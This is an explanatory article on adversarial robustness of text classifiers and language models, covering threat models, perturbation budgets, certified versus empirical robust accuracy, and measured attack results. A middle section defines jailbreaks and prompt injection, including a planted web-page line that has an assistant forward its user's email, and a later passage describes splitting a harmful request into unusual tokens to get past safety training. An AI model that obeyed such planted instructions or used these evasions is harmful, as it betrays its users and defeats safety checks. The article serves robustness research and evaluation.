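# How text attackers are bounded: perturbation budgets for language models and what robustness certificates guarantee

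## What a threat model and a perturbation budget are

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage one label from a fixed list. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) trained one on news items with four labels: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. One item reported that the South African township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism", and the classifier labelled it World with 57% confidence. When the researchers changed a single letter, turning "mood" into "mooP", the classifier labelled it Science/Technology with 95% confidence.

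The altered sentence is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Researchers were studying such inputs by 2004, when spammers were already evading spam filters by padding their messages with innocent words. Research grew quickly about a decade later, after experiments showed that alterations too faint to see could change an image classifier's answer. Small changes to the input can also make language models err.

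In the Soweto sentence, the change from "mood" to "mooP" is a perturbation. Its size is measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, which here is one. The edits are counted in characters because this classifier takes characters as input. Most language models take tokens, which are often words or parts of words, so the count depends on how the model splits the text. A budget is the rule that limits the attacker. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to at most 10% of a text's characters, or nine in the Soweto sentence. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the intended result. It was above 90% within that budget, when only wrong answers with at least 90% confidence counted as successes.

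In a test on 600 news items, half of them altered, the median accuracy of human readers was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. So the attack had mostly left the right answers unchanged, and the classifier had misclassified the altered items.

### The four parts of a threat model

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies which attacks the model withstands. A threat model defines those attacks by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and resources. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use a similar scheme of goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could replace the Soweto item with a football report,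 and the label would rightly change.

The attacker's goal can be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Often only one kind of error helps the attacker. A spammer, for example, wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and gains nothing when ordinary mail lands in the spam folder.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and look at the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also includes gray-box attackers in between, who might know a model's design but not its learned parameters. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the white-box case. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows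 less, but the reverse is not always true. They also insist that defenders assume an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Most of the defences that had failed by 2019 failed because their inventors had tested them only weakly.

Permitted actions are the kinds of change the attacker may make. In the news experiment, the attacker could swap, insert or delete characters, but only if the result was not a word in the classifier's vocabulary. "Mood" could become "mooP" but not "wood", since a real word is more likely to change the meaning.

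An attacker's resources are queries, computing power and time, and how much of these an attack needs depends on what the attacker knows about the model. The white-box attack computes the gradient, which estimates how much each possible character swap would increase the classifier's error. One forward and one backward pass through the network cover all the swaps. An attacker without the gradient has to try the swaps. The Soweto sentence has 98 characters, so with an alphabet of 70 there are 98 × 69 = 6,762 single substitutions to test before choosing one letter. A limit of a thousand queries per user would hamper this attacker, but not one who had a copy of the model.

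A threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking a defence. Suppose a defence is claimed to withstand any three word substitutions, and someone fools it with a complete paraphrase. By the standard of Carlini and colleagues, this is useful research because it shows that the claim may matter little in practice. But it does not break the defence, because the claim did not cover paraphrases.

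### Perturbation sets and robust accuracy

Permitted actions and a budget together define a perturbation set. Write x for the original text and B(x) for all the texts an attacker may submit in its place. If the budget is a distance D with a limit ε, then

B(x) = { x′ : D(x, x′) ≤ ε }.

The set can also be defined without a distance. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word in a film review a short list of permitted substitutes, including the word itself. Their B(x) contains every review formed by picking one entry from each list.

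A classifier f is robust at a text x with true label y if f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x). Robust accuracy is the share of test texts at which this holds. A single misclassified x′ in B(x) makes x count as a failure, however rare such errors are. Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because B(x) contains x itself.

Researchers can compute robust accuracy exactly when the budget is tiny. Running a classifier on 6,762 versions of the Soweto sentence, for example, is easy. But in the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the median review had 10^31 permitted versions, and the most for any review was 10^271. Nobody can check that many one by one, so researchers bound robust accuracy from above and below.

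An attack gives an upper bound. If a search finds a fooling version for 60% of the test texts, robust accuracy is at most 40%, and a better search might push it lower. A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof that no text in B(x) changes the answer, typically by way of a calculation that covers the whole set without listing its members. Where the budget is a number, the largest budget for which the proof goes through at a given input is the certified radius. So

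certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Jia and colleagues measured both ends on 1,000 film reviews. Their attack was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them. These are the results for one type of network under three kinds of training:

| Training | Certified accuracy (lower bound) | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) |
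|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Standard, plus randomly altered reviews | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Training to make the certificate succeed | 74.2% | 75.0% |

In the bottom row the two bounds nearly meet, so we know the true figure to within a percentage point. The method in that row also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The middle row is much less informative, because adding randomly altered reviews to the training data may have produced a model with 35% robust accuracy or one with almost none. The attack may have missed altered reviews that would fool the model, or the proof method may have been too crude to confirm robustness the model had.

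Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it can be far too high. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) examined a film-review classifier that kept 66.73% accuracy under a standard character-level attack, against 20.11% for an ordinarily trained model. But the training had also made the classifier almost 100% confident in every answer, right or wrong. The attack is guided by small changes in confidence, and there were hardly any to follow. The researchers rescaled the confidences to a sensible range, searched for fooling texts on the rescaled version, and tested those texts on the original classifier. Its accuracy fell to 22.89%, so nearly all of its apparent advantage had come from the failure of the first search. A valid certificate avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone's skill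 at searching, though it covers only the texts in B(x).

### Why the image budget does not carry over to text

Research on images settled early on a simple budget. A digital image is a grid of numbers, and the attacker may change every one of them, but none by more than ε:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

A typical limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this limit in *Position* as their example of a simple threat model.

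In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) argues that the perturbation is kept small to preserve the image's label, rather than to hide the change from people. Nobody has labelled the altered image, but if the change is too small to turn a cat into a dog, the old label still applies, and a researcher can score the classifier's answer without asking a person. On this view, ε should be as large as possible while the labels stay correct. Goodfellow calls this setup a toy game that is valuable for research because it is clear and hard to win, but irrelevant to most practical security.

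In text, a small distance between two inputs does not guarantee that they share a label. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example "this was a good movie". Changing "good" to "bad" replaces only one word, yet a sentiment classifier should change its answer. A large distance does not imply a new label either, since a reviewer could reword an entire page without changing the verdict.

Text is also discrete. A pixel can go from 100 to 101, but no word lies one hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". Language models turn words into lists of numbers internally, and an experimenter can adjust those numbers slightly, as with pixels. But most of the resulting lists correspond to no word, so a real attacker couldn't type them. Comparing texts is also harder when their lengths differ. Two images of the same size can be compared pixel by pixel, but inserting one word at the start of a sentence shifts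 every later word by one position, so a comparison by position finds almost no matches. Edit distance handles this, but it requires choosing which unit to count and which operations to allow.

The word lists of Jia and colleagues are probably the nearest equivalent to the pixel budget. They draw the comparison themselves, since every word may change, but each only a little. Small changes in vocabulary can still add up to large ones. When the researchers grouped all words connected by chains of near-synonyms, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Partly for this reason, they define the permitted substitutes relative to the original text and forbid replacing the same word twice.

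### Five constraints on an attacker

Distance is only one way to limit an attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that research on small perturbations described few real threats. As part of that argument, they asked what the attacker has to keep intact. Most of their cases involve images, video or sound, but all five of their constraints have counterparts in text.

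- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives a text chosen by someone else and may make only changes that no human could detect. Replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same would qualify. "MooP" would not.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker again starts from a given text, and may change it visibly and heavily as long as the content survives. Someone who reposts a banned article can reword every sentence, provided that readers still learn the same things from it.
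- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker writes whatever they like, but a person who sees it must take it for the real thing. A fake hotel review has to read as though a guest wrote it.
- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker writes whatever they like around a payload that must arrive. Spam is the standard case. The advertisement has to get through, and odd spelling or an obviously commercial tone does not matter much. Gilmer and colleagues note that getting any spam past a filter is a different task from getting one particular message past it.
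- *Unconstrained input.* Anything goes, including strings of random symbols. A user alone with a chatbot is in this position, since there is no one else to notice.

The notation B(x) requires an original text x, which exists when someone is disguising a particular article. The fake reviewer and the chatbot user write from scratch, so a limit on distance from the original, such as "at most three edits", has no meaning for them unless a researcher supplies a starting text.

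### Classifiers, chat models, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The classifiers discussed so far return a label that can be checked against the right answer. An instruction-following model, such as a chatbot's, returns free text. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to this, because a test has to compare whole distributions of possible responses, and people disagree about which responses are acceptable. Rando and colleagues add another reason why a distance budget fits these models less well. With images, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a cat with a dog changes the right answer, so it isn't an attack, and researchers needed a limit that excluded it. A harmful response is wrong whatever the prompt was, so any prompt that produces one can count as an attack, however far it is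 from the original. The older framework fits better when a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts harmful or harmless, screens prompts before they reach the model. A harmful prompt can then serve as x, and its disguised versions as B(x).

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks on instruction-following models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that a model reads while working for someone else, such as a line in a web page telling an assistant to forward its user's email. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Official usage can be broader. Vassilev and colleagues call the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection, because their general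 term also covers users who override an application designer's instructions. The distinction matters for budgets because the two attackers control different parts of the input. A jailbreaker typically writes the whole of the user's message. Someone planting instructions in a web page controls only that passage, not the user's request or the designer's instructions, and has to write it without knowing exactly what will surround it.

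## Budgets that count edits to characters, tokens or words

The edit distance defined above bears the name of Vladimir Levenshtein, a Soviet mathematician who introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, write it as a recursion. Let |a| be the length of a text a, and let a⁻ be the same text without its first symbol. Then

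lev(a, b) = |a| if b is empty, and |b| if a is empty;

lev(a, b) = lev(a⁻, b⁻) if a and b start with the same symbol;

lev(a, b) = 1 + min{ lev(a⁻, b⁻), lev(a⁻, b), lev(a, b⁻) } otherwise.

The three terms in the last line stand for substituting the first symbol of a, deleting it, and inserting a new symbol in front of it.

The edit distance between "cat" and "coat" equals the distance between "at" and "oat", because both words start with "c". "At" and "oat" start with different letters, so their distance is one plus the smallest distance left after a substitution, a deletion or an insertion. Substituting "o" for "a" leaves "t" and "at", at distance 1. Deleting "a" leaves "t" and "oat", at distance 2. Inserting "o" leaves "at" and "at", at distance 0. The smallest is 0, so the edit distance between "cat" and "coat" is 1 + 0 = 1.

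Other edit distances allow different operations. Hamming distance allows only substitutions, so it is defined only for texts of equal length. Damerau–Levenshtein distance adds the swap of two neighbouring symbols, a common typing error. In 1964 Frederick Damerau reported that over 80% of the misspellings in an information-retrieval system were a single insertion, deletion, substitution or swap. An insertion-only budget suits an attacker who can add text but can't alter the existing text, such as someone who posts a comment under an article that a model will summarise.

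| Distance | Permitted operations | form → from | stop → tops | cat → coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | Substitution | 2 | 4 | undefined |
| Levenshtein | Substitution, insertion, deletion | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Damerau–Levenshtein | The same, plus swaps of neighbours | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Insertion-only | Insertion | impossible | impossible | 1 |

A model that withstands "any one edit" may not withstand "from" in place of "form", depending on which distance the claim uses.

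### How fast the perturbation set grows

A text of 100 characters, written in an alphabet of 95 printable characters, has at most 18,995 neighbours at edit distance one. A substitution can change any of the 100 characters into any of 94 others, which gives 9,400 texts. An insertion can put any of 95 characters into any of 101 positions, which gives 9,595 texts, but 100 of these are duplicates, since adding an "e" before or after the "e" in "Hello" produces the same string. That leaves 9,495. Deletions add at most 100, and fewer if the text has double letters, since deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo".

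A researcher can run a classifier on all of those, but not on what comes next. For a text of n symbols over an alphabet of m, the number of texts with exactly k substitutions is

C(n, k) × (m − 1)^k,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. In this example, that is 44 million texts for two substitutions, 134 billion for three and about 10^33 for ten.

The set is larger still when the budget counts tokens, because a token can be replaced with any other in the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one substitution in a 20-token text can produce 20 × 127,999 different texts, or about 2.6 million. Two substitutions can produce about 3 trillion. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) lists the usual budgets as one to five token substitutions, or one to ten token edits of any kind. Five substitutions in 20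 tokens can produce about 5 × 10^29 texts.

Charmer, an attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, searches a small part of the set by making one character edit at a time. It first places a space at each position in turn, between characters as well as on them, and measures how far this pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer. It then tries every character at the 20 most sensitive positions, keeps the most damaging result and starts again from there. For the 100-character text, each edit takes 201 queries to rank the positions and 20 × 96 = 1,920 to try the candidates (95 characters, plus deletion). Ten edits therefore take about 21,000 queries, while the set contains more than 10^33 texts. A failed search is weak evidence of robustness because it covers almost none of the set.

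### Characters, words and tokens

The size of a change depends on the unit. Changing "the film was good" to "the film was not good" takes four character edits, counting the space, but only one word edit, so it fits a budget of one word but not a budget of three characters. Changing "notable" to "not able" takes one character edit but two word edits, because one word is replaced and another is inserted. Even a one-character budget allows some reversals of meaning, such as changing "now recommended" to "not recommended".

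A word budget doesn't limit how different the new word may be. Replacing "good" with either "fine" or "unwatchable" counts as one edit. This matters because one word is often all an attacker needs. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most of the successful attacks replaced a single word. Word attacks are much larger than character attacks when measured in characters. On film-review sentences, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer, a character attack, with TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. Both fooled the same classifier at least 95% of the time, but the average distance was 1.5 characters for Charmer and 17 for TextFooler.

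Two identical texts can be many token edits apart. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, normally splits a given string in one fixed way, called the canonical tokenization, but its vocabulary usually permits many others. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of "revolution", which might be one token, the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or ten single letters. The character distance between these versions is zero, but the token distance from the one-token version is four for the four-token split and ten for the single letters. Someone who runs the model themselves, or can send it tokens directly, can choose any split, while someone typing into a chat window gets the one the tokenizer produces.

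How much does the split matter? Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three instruction-tuned models the questions of 20 benchmarks, with the text unchanged but the tokens split more finely than usual. They tried random splits and also the extreme case in which every character is its own token. The models had never trained on such input. These are the shares of normal performance they kept:

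| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The best of the three lost less than a tenth of its performance when nearly every token in the prompt had changed. Performance fell as the splits became finer, but unusual splits helped on some tasks. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of long numbers from the right instead of the left, Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The tolerance for unusual splits seems to come from instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to answer requests. Models without it produced gibberish when the prompt was split into single characters.

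Later work makes the result look less general. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 24% of its performance on average, roughly twice its loss in the English study, though the tasks differed. Qwen3-8B lost 11% and Gemma-3-12B 10%. English was among the more stable languages. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tracked one model through training and found that different splits of the same prompt led to increasingly similar internal states, but never identical ones.

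Splits chosen by an attacker can also do more damage than random ones. Ghosh and Jyothi cite a 2025 attack that searched for ways to split a harmful request into tokens until one got past the model's safety training. The attack didn't change a letter of the request, so its size under a character budget is zero. A character budget therefore misses part of what an attacker who can choose tokens can do. A token budget is too broad for attackers who can only submit text, because it includes splits that no typed text can produce.

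### Fixed and relative budgets

A fixed budget, such as "at most three edits", is the same for a text message and a contract. A relative budget, such as the 10% of characters that Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed, grows with the text. In a 2,000-character email it would permit 200 edits, and an attacker could make them all in one place, which is enough to rewrite two or three sentences. A relative budget therefore allows very large changes to long texts unless it also restricts how the edits are spread.

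Fixed budgets can be too strict for long texts. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, includes altered test texts that differ from the originals by 54.2 characters on average, mostly because one alteration replaces every Polish accented letter with the plain Latin one, such as "ł" with "l". None of the usual fixed budgets would allow that many edits, but they amount to only about 8% of the length, and an automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged 97.6%.

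Percentage budgets also depend on the unit being counted. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a 10% rate means one typing error in every tenth word, which is roughly 2% of the characters in ordinary English. The 10% used by Ebrahimi and colleagues is a share of characters, so it is about five times as much. At high rates, the text may become unreadable. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) tests typing errors at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on its own scale, and treats the highest as a stress test because it may destroy information that the task requires.

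### What a few edits do to models

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer against BERT and RoBERTa, language models that others had trained further as classifiers. The five tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news items and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The budget was ten character edits, or twenty for the longer news items. Charmer succeeded in 96.9% to 100% of attempts, with 1.1 to 3.7 edits on average. On the film reviews, a single edit was enough in 64% of cases. A faster version succeeded in 93.5% to 97.1% of attempts on three tasks against Llama 2-Chat, a chat model that the researchers had prompted to act as a classifier, with 1.7 to 2.6 edits on average.

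Such results depend on which edits the attacker may make, as well as how many. Earlier defences against misspellings had done well in tests with five extra restrictions. The attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word, edit words of fewer than four letters, edit the same word twice, or use anything but lowercase English letters. Under all five, Charmer succeeded only 0.96% of the time against a defence that treats similarly spelled words as the same word. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues lifted just the restriction to lowercase letters, its success rate rose to 98.09%. Against a spelling corrector, the same change raised it from 70.34% to 99.22%. The restrictions reasonably aim to keep each word legible, but a real attacker can use capital letters.

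An attacker, or a careless user, might alter the model's instruction instead of the text to be classified, and then a single change affects every answer. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and the older Flan-T5, with three classification tasks and six instructions for each. They used a greedy search to look for the most damaging version of each instruction. Character edits turned "classify" into "clahsify", for example, while word swaps turned "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion". On average, the models lost 7.7% of their original accuracy with character edits and 17.4% with word swaps, where a 10% loss would mean a fall from 90% accuracy to 81%.

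These losses are much smaller than Charmer's success rates might suggest, but Charmer looks for a new edit for each text, whereas here one altered instruction has to mislead the model on a whole dataset. The search for that instruction also limited queries, not edits, so the results don't show what a given number of edits can do. The word swaps changed the instruction's meaning more than the character edits did, which may partly explain their greater effect. Asking the model to repair the instruction before using it reduced the loss to 0.016 for character edits, but only to 0.130 for word swaps.

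Newer models still stumble over typing errors. Zhu and colleagues altered one character in every tenth word, at random, in questions on reading comprehension, common sense and school mathematics. In one version they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and in another they swapped two adjacent letters. The average accuracies were as follows, with smaller samples for the two rows on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026:

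| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking mode | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Oddly, GPT-5.4 lost more when it reasoned at length before answering.

Other measurements from 2026 vary a good deal. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered six multiple-choice benchmarks with changes such as typing errors and merged or split words. The most harmful alteration of this kind lowered scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and between 7.1 and 9.4 for the open-weight models. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about 2%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*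 (2026) tested 41 models on sorting user requests by purpose. Among the more accurate models, typing errors lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for one and by between 6.9 and 26 for the others, and accuracy on clean text did not predict the loss. These results come from a single run, so the exact ranking may not hold.

In some model families, larger models are more robust to typing errors. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that typing errors at a rate of 20% changed 16% of the answers of a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6% of the answers of one with 9 billion. The effect also depended on the kind of text. The errors changed 28% of the smaller model's answers on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but at most 3% on descriptions of patients, which mention the important symptoms in more than one way.

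None of these 2026 studies searched for the most damaging edits to each question, so GPT-5.4's 81.5% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy at this budget. The bound is probably loose. Given how few edits Charmer needed against older models, a targeted search would likely do more damage than random typos. But Charmer uses the model's confidence in each possible answer, which is harder to get from a commercial model that returns only text.

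### What an edit count measures

An edit count measures how much of a text's surface has changed. Once the unit and the operations are fixed, anyone can compute the same number without human judges or a second model. The set of texts within k edits is also defined precisely enough to prove theorems about, and some of the certificates discussed later rely on such theorems.

The number of characters changed is a poor measure of harm to the model. Zhu and colleagues tested typing errors and also added fillers such as "um" and "you know" to the questions. An "um" with its comma and space adds four characters, more than any of their typing errors changed, yet Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 84.5% to 84.0%. Swapped letters lowered it to 56.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to tokenization, because a misspelled word breaks into token fragments the model has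 rarely seen, while a filler consists of familiar tokens. The number of tokens changed is a poor measure too. Errors typical of scanned text broke up the words of the mathematics problems about three times as much as swapped letters did, but lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 2 points, compared with 16 for the swaps. Those figures come from small samples, but the gap is wide.

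Where the edits fall matters more. Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences and misspelled either the relevant part or an equally long piece of the padding. Accuracy fell by 21 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second. In ordinary problems, the models went from a right to a wrong answer 77% of the time when a swap hit a number, and 33% of the time otherwise. The 77% overstates the models' fragility, because the budget allows edits that change the correct answer. If a swap turns 16 into 61, for example, the test marks a model wrong for giving the new correct answer.

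Many benchmarks avoid edits that change the meaning of the text. Romanou and colleagues checked samples of their altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. They mostly used a language model as judge, with human experts for the riskiest kinds of edit. This separate check was necessary because a changed digit, a misspelled adjective and an invisible character each count as one edit.

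Robustness in one unit also need not carry over to another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained classifiers of film reviews on adversarial examples, using single character edits for some and word replacements for others, and then attacked them in both ways:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one-character attacks | Success of word attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
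| On character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| On word replacements | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training a classifier on character edits cut the success of character attacks by two thirds but did not help against word attacks. Training on word replacements helped somewhat against word attacks and, if anything, made the classifier slightly more vulnerable to character edits. These results give no reason to expect a spam filter trained on misspellings to withstand synonyms.

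## Budgets that require the meaning to stay the same

Under a word budget, replacing "good" with "unwatchable" counts as no bigger a change than replacing it with "fine". To rule out words like "unwatchable", many researchers require the altered text to keep the original meaning, which they call semantic preservation. As with small changes to an image, the aim is for the original label to stay correct. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) mention an odd exception in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. If a classifier tells modern English from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

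Researchers limit changes in meaning with a list of permitted synonyms for each word, a minimum similarity score, or the judgment of a person or another language model, because no formula can determine whether two texts mean the same thing. Many attacks combine these methods.

### Synonym lists

The word lists described earlier are budgets of this kind. If S(x, i) is the list for position i of a text x with L words, the perturbation set is the product

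B(x) = S(x, 1) × S(x, 2) × … × S(x, L),

and its size is |S(x, 1)| × |S(x, 2)| × … × |S(x, L)|.

The sentence "a funny film with great actors" has 1 × 4 × 3 × 1 × 5 × 2 = 120 possible versions if "a" and "with" must stay and the lists allow four choices for "funny", three for "film", five for "great" and two for "actors", counting the original word each time. *SAFER* (2020) also limits how many words may change. A limit of one leaves 11 of the 120 versions, and a limit of two leaves 46. Longer texts have far larger sets. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word, and ten words with eight substitutes each give 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, versions.

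Applying the lists is as mechanical as counting edits, which suits the certificates discussed later. Meaning is judged when the lists are made. Some researchers take substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Others use words that a model represents with similar numbers, as Jia and colleagues did and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) still does.

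A synonym in one context can be wrong in another. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". "Commend" could replace "recommend" here, but WordNet also lists "urge", which fits a different sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. They examined PWWS, an attack that takes substitutes from WordNet without checking which sense the sentence requires. It replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 news items. About 20% of the substitutes were synonyms in the required sense, and 75% were synonyms only in some other sense. An automatic tool decided which sense each sentence required, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is large. Lists of words with similar embeddings contained even fewer synonyms. Of the 30 candidates for each word, only about one on average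 was a synonym in any sense, according to WordNet.

### Thresholds on embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word or a sentence, so that items used in similar ways get similar numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Researchers usually compare two arrows u and v by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

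which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The budget is then a threshold τ:

B(x) = { x′ : cos(e(x), e(x′)) ≥ τ },

where e(x) is the embedding of the text x. Many attacks also set a threshold for each replaced word and its substitute.

Published attacks have used very different thresholds for sentence similarity. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists minimums of 0.936 for BAE, 0.878 for TextFooler and only 0.2 for BERT-Attack. BAE and BERT-Attack choose substitute words in much the same way, but on news items BAE succeeded 14% of the time and BERT-Attack 79%.

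Antonyms are a problem for this kind of budget. Models learn word embeddings from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in nearly the same contexts. Almost any sentence about an expensive hotel, for example, could be about a cheap one. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) found "cheaper" among the nearest neighbours of "expensive", and "west" as the nearest neighbour of "east". Its remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing embeddings to push known antonyms apart until they are at least at right angles and pull known synonyms together, while otherwise keeping neighbouring words about as close as they were. Afterwards "cheaper" was no longer among the nearest neighbours of "expensive". The method needs large dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms, which many languages lack, as *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) points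 out for Turkish.

Chiang and Lee tested how well thresholds work after this repair. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, the similarity of counter-fitted word embeddings scored 0.98 at telling true synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 at telling true synonyms from synonyms for the wrong sense of the word. Sentence embeddings could not separate even antonyms from synonyms, because sentences that share most of their words get similar embeddings, whatever the remaining words mean. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news item, antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Replacing the words with random common ones mostly left the similarity above 0.8, while attacks often set their thresholds around 0.85 or lower.

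### How acceptable swaps add up

Suppose a hotel review praises "relaxed staff, simple rooms and unusual food". One could defend replacing "relaxed" with "casual", "simple" with "basic", or "unusual" with "odd", but with all three changes the review reads like a complaint.

Hauser and colleagues estimated how much this matters. They showed crowdworkers single word swaps in context and asked whether the meaning had survived, on a scale from 1 to 7. For TextFooler, only 24% of the swaps scored above 5, the value for "somewhat agree", and the other three attacks did worse. If a share q of single swaps is acceptable, and the swaps are independent, then a text with k swaps contains only acceptable ones with probability q^k. Averaged over all successful attacks, this gives

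P(valid) ≈ Σ p(k) q^k,

where p(k) is the share of attacks that change k words. With q = 0.24, the probability is 24% for one swap, 6% for two and 1.4% for three. Hauser and colleagues concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. Even a much better attack would suffer from this. TextFooler changes about nine words in a typical news item, and if 90% of single swaps were acceptable, only 39% of texts with nine swaps would be free of bad ones.

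That estimate is strict, because one poor swap makes the whole text invalid, even though such a swap often doesn't change the correct label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. They gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts, across nine attacks. So most altered texts kept their original label, which is what matters when testing sentiment classifiers, even if their meaning had shifted. But a drop of 17 percentage points is large enough to distort a measured success rate.

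### The re-evaluation of two synonym attacks

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and an earlier attack that uses a genetic algorithm. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed that a valid attack should average at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one text, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker also found 39% more errors in the altered texts than in the originals.

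*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, had reported much better results. Its judges rated each altered text as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and film reviews averaged 0.91 on a scale where 1 means similar. Morris and colleagues attribute the better results to the question the judges were asked, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things.

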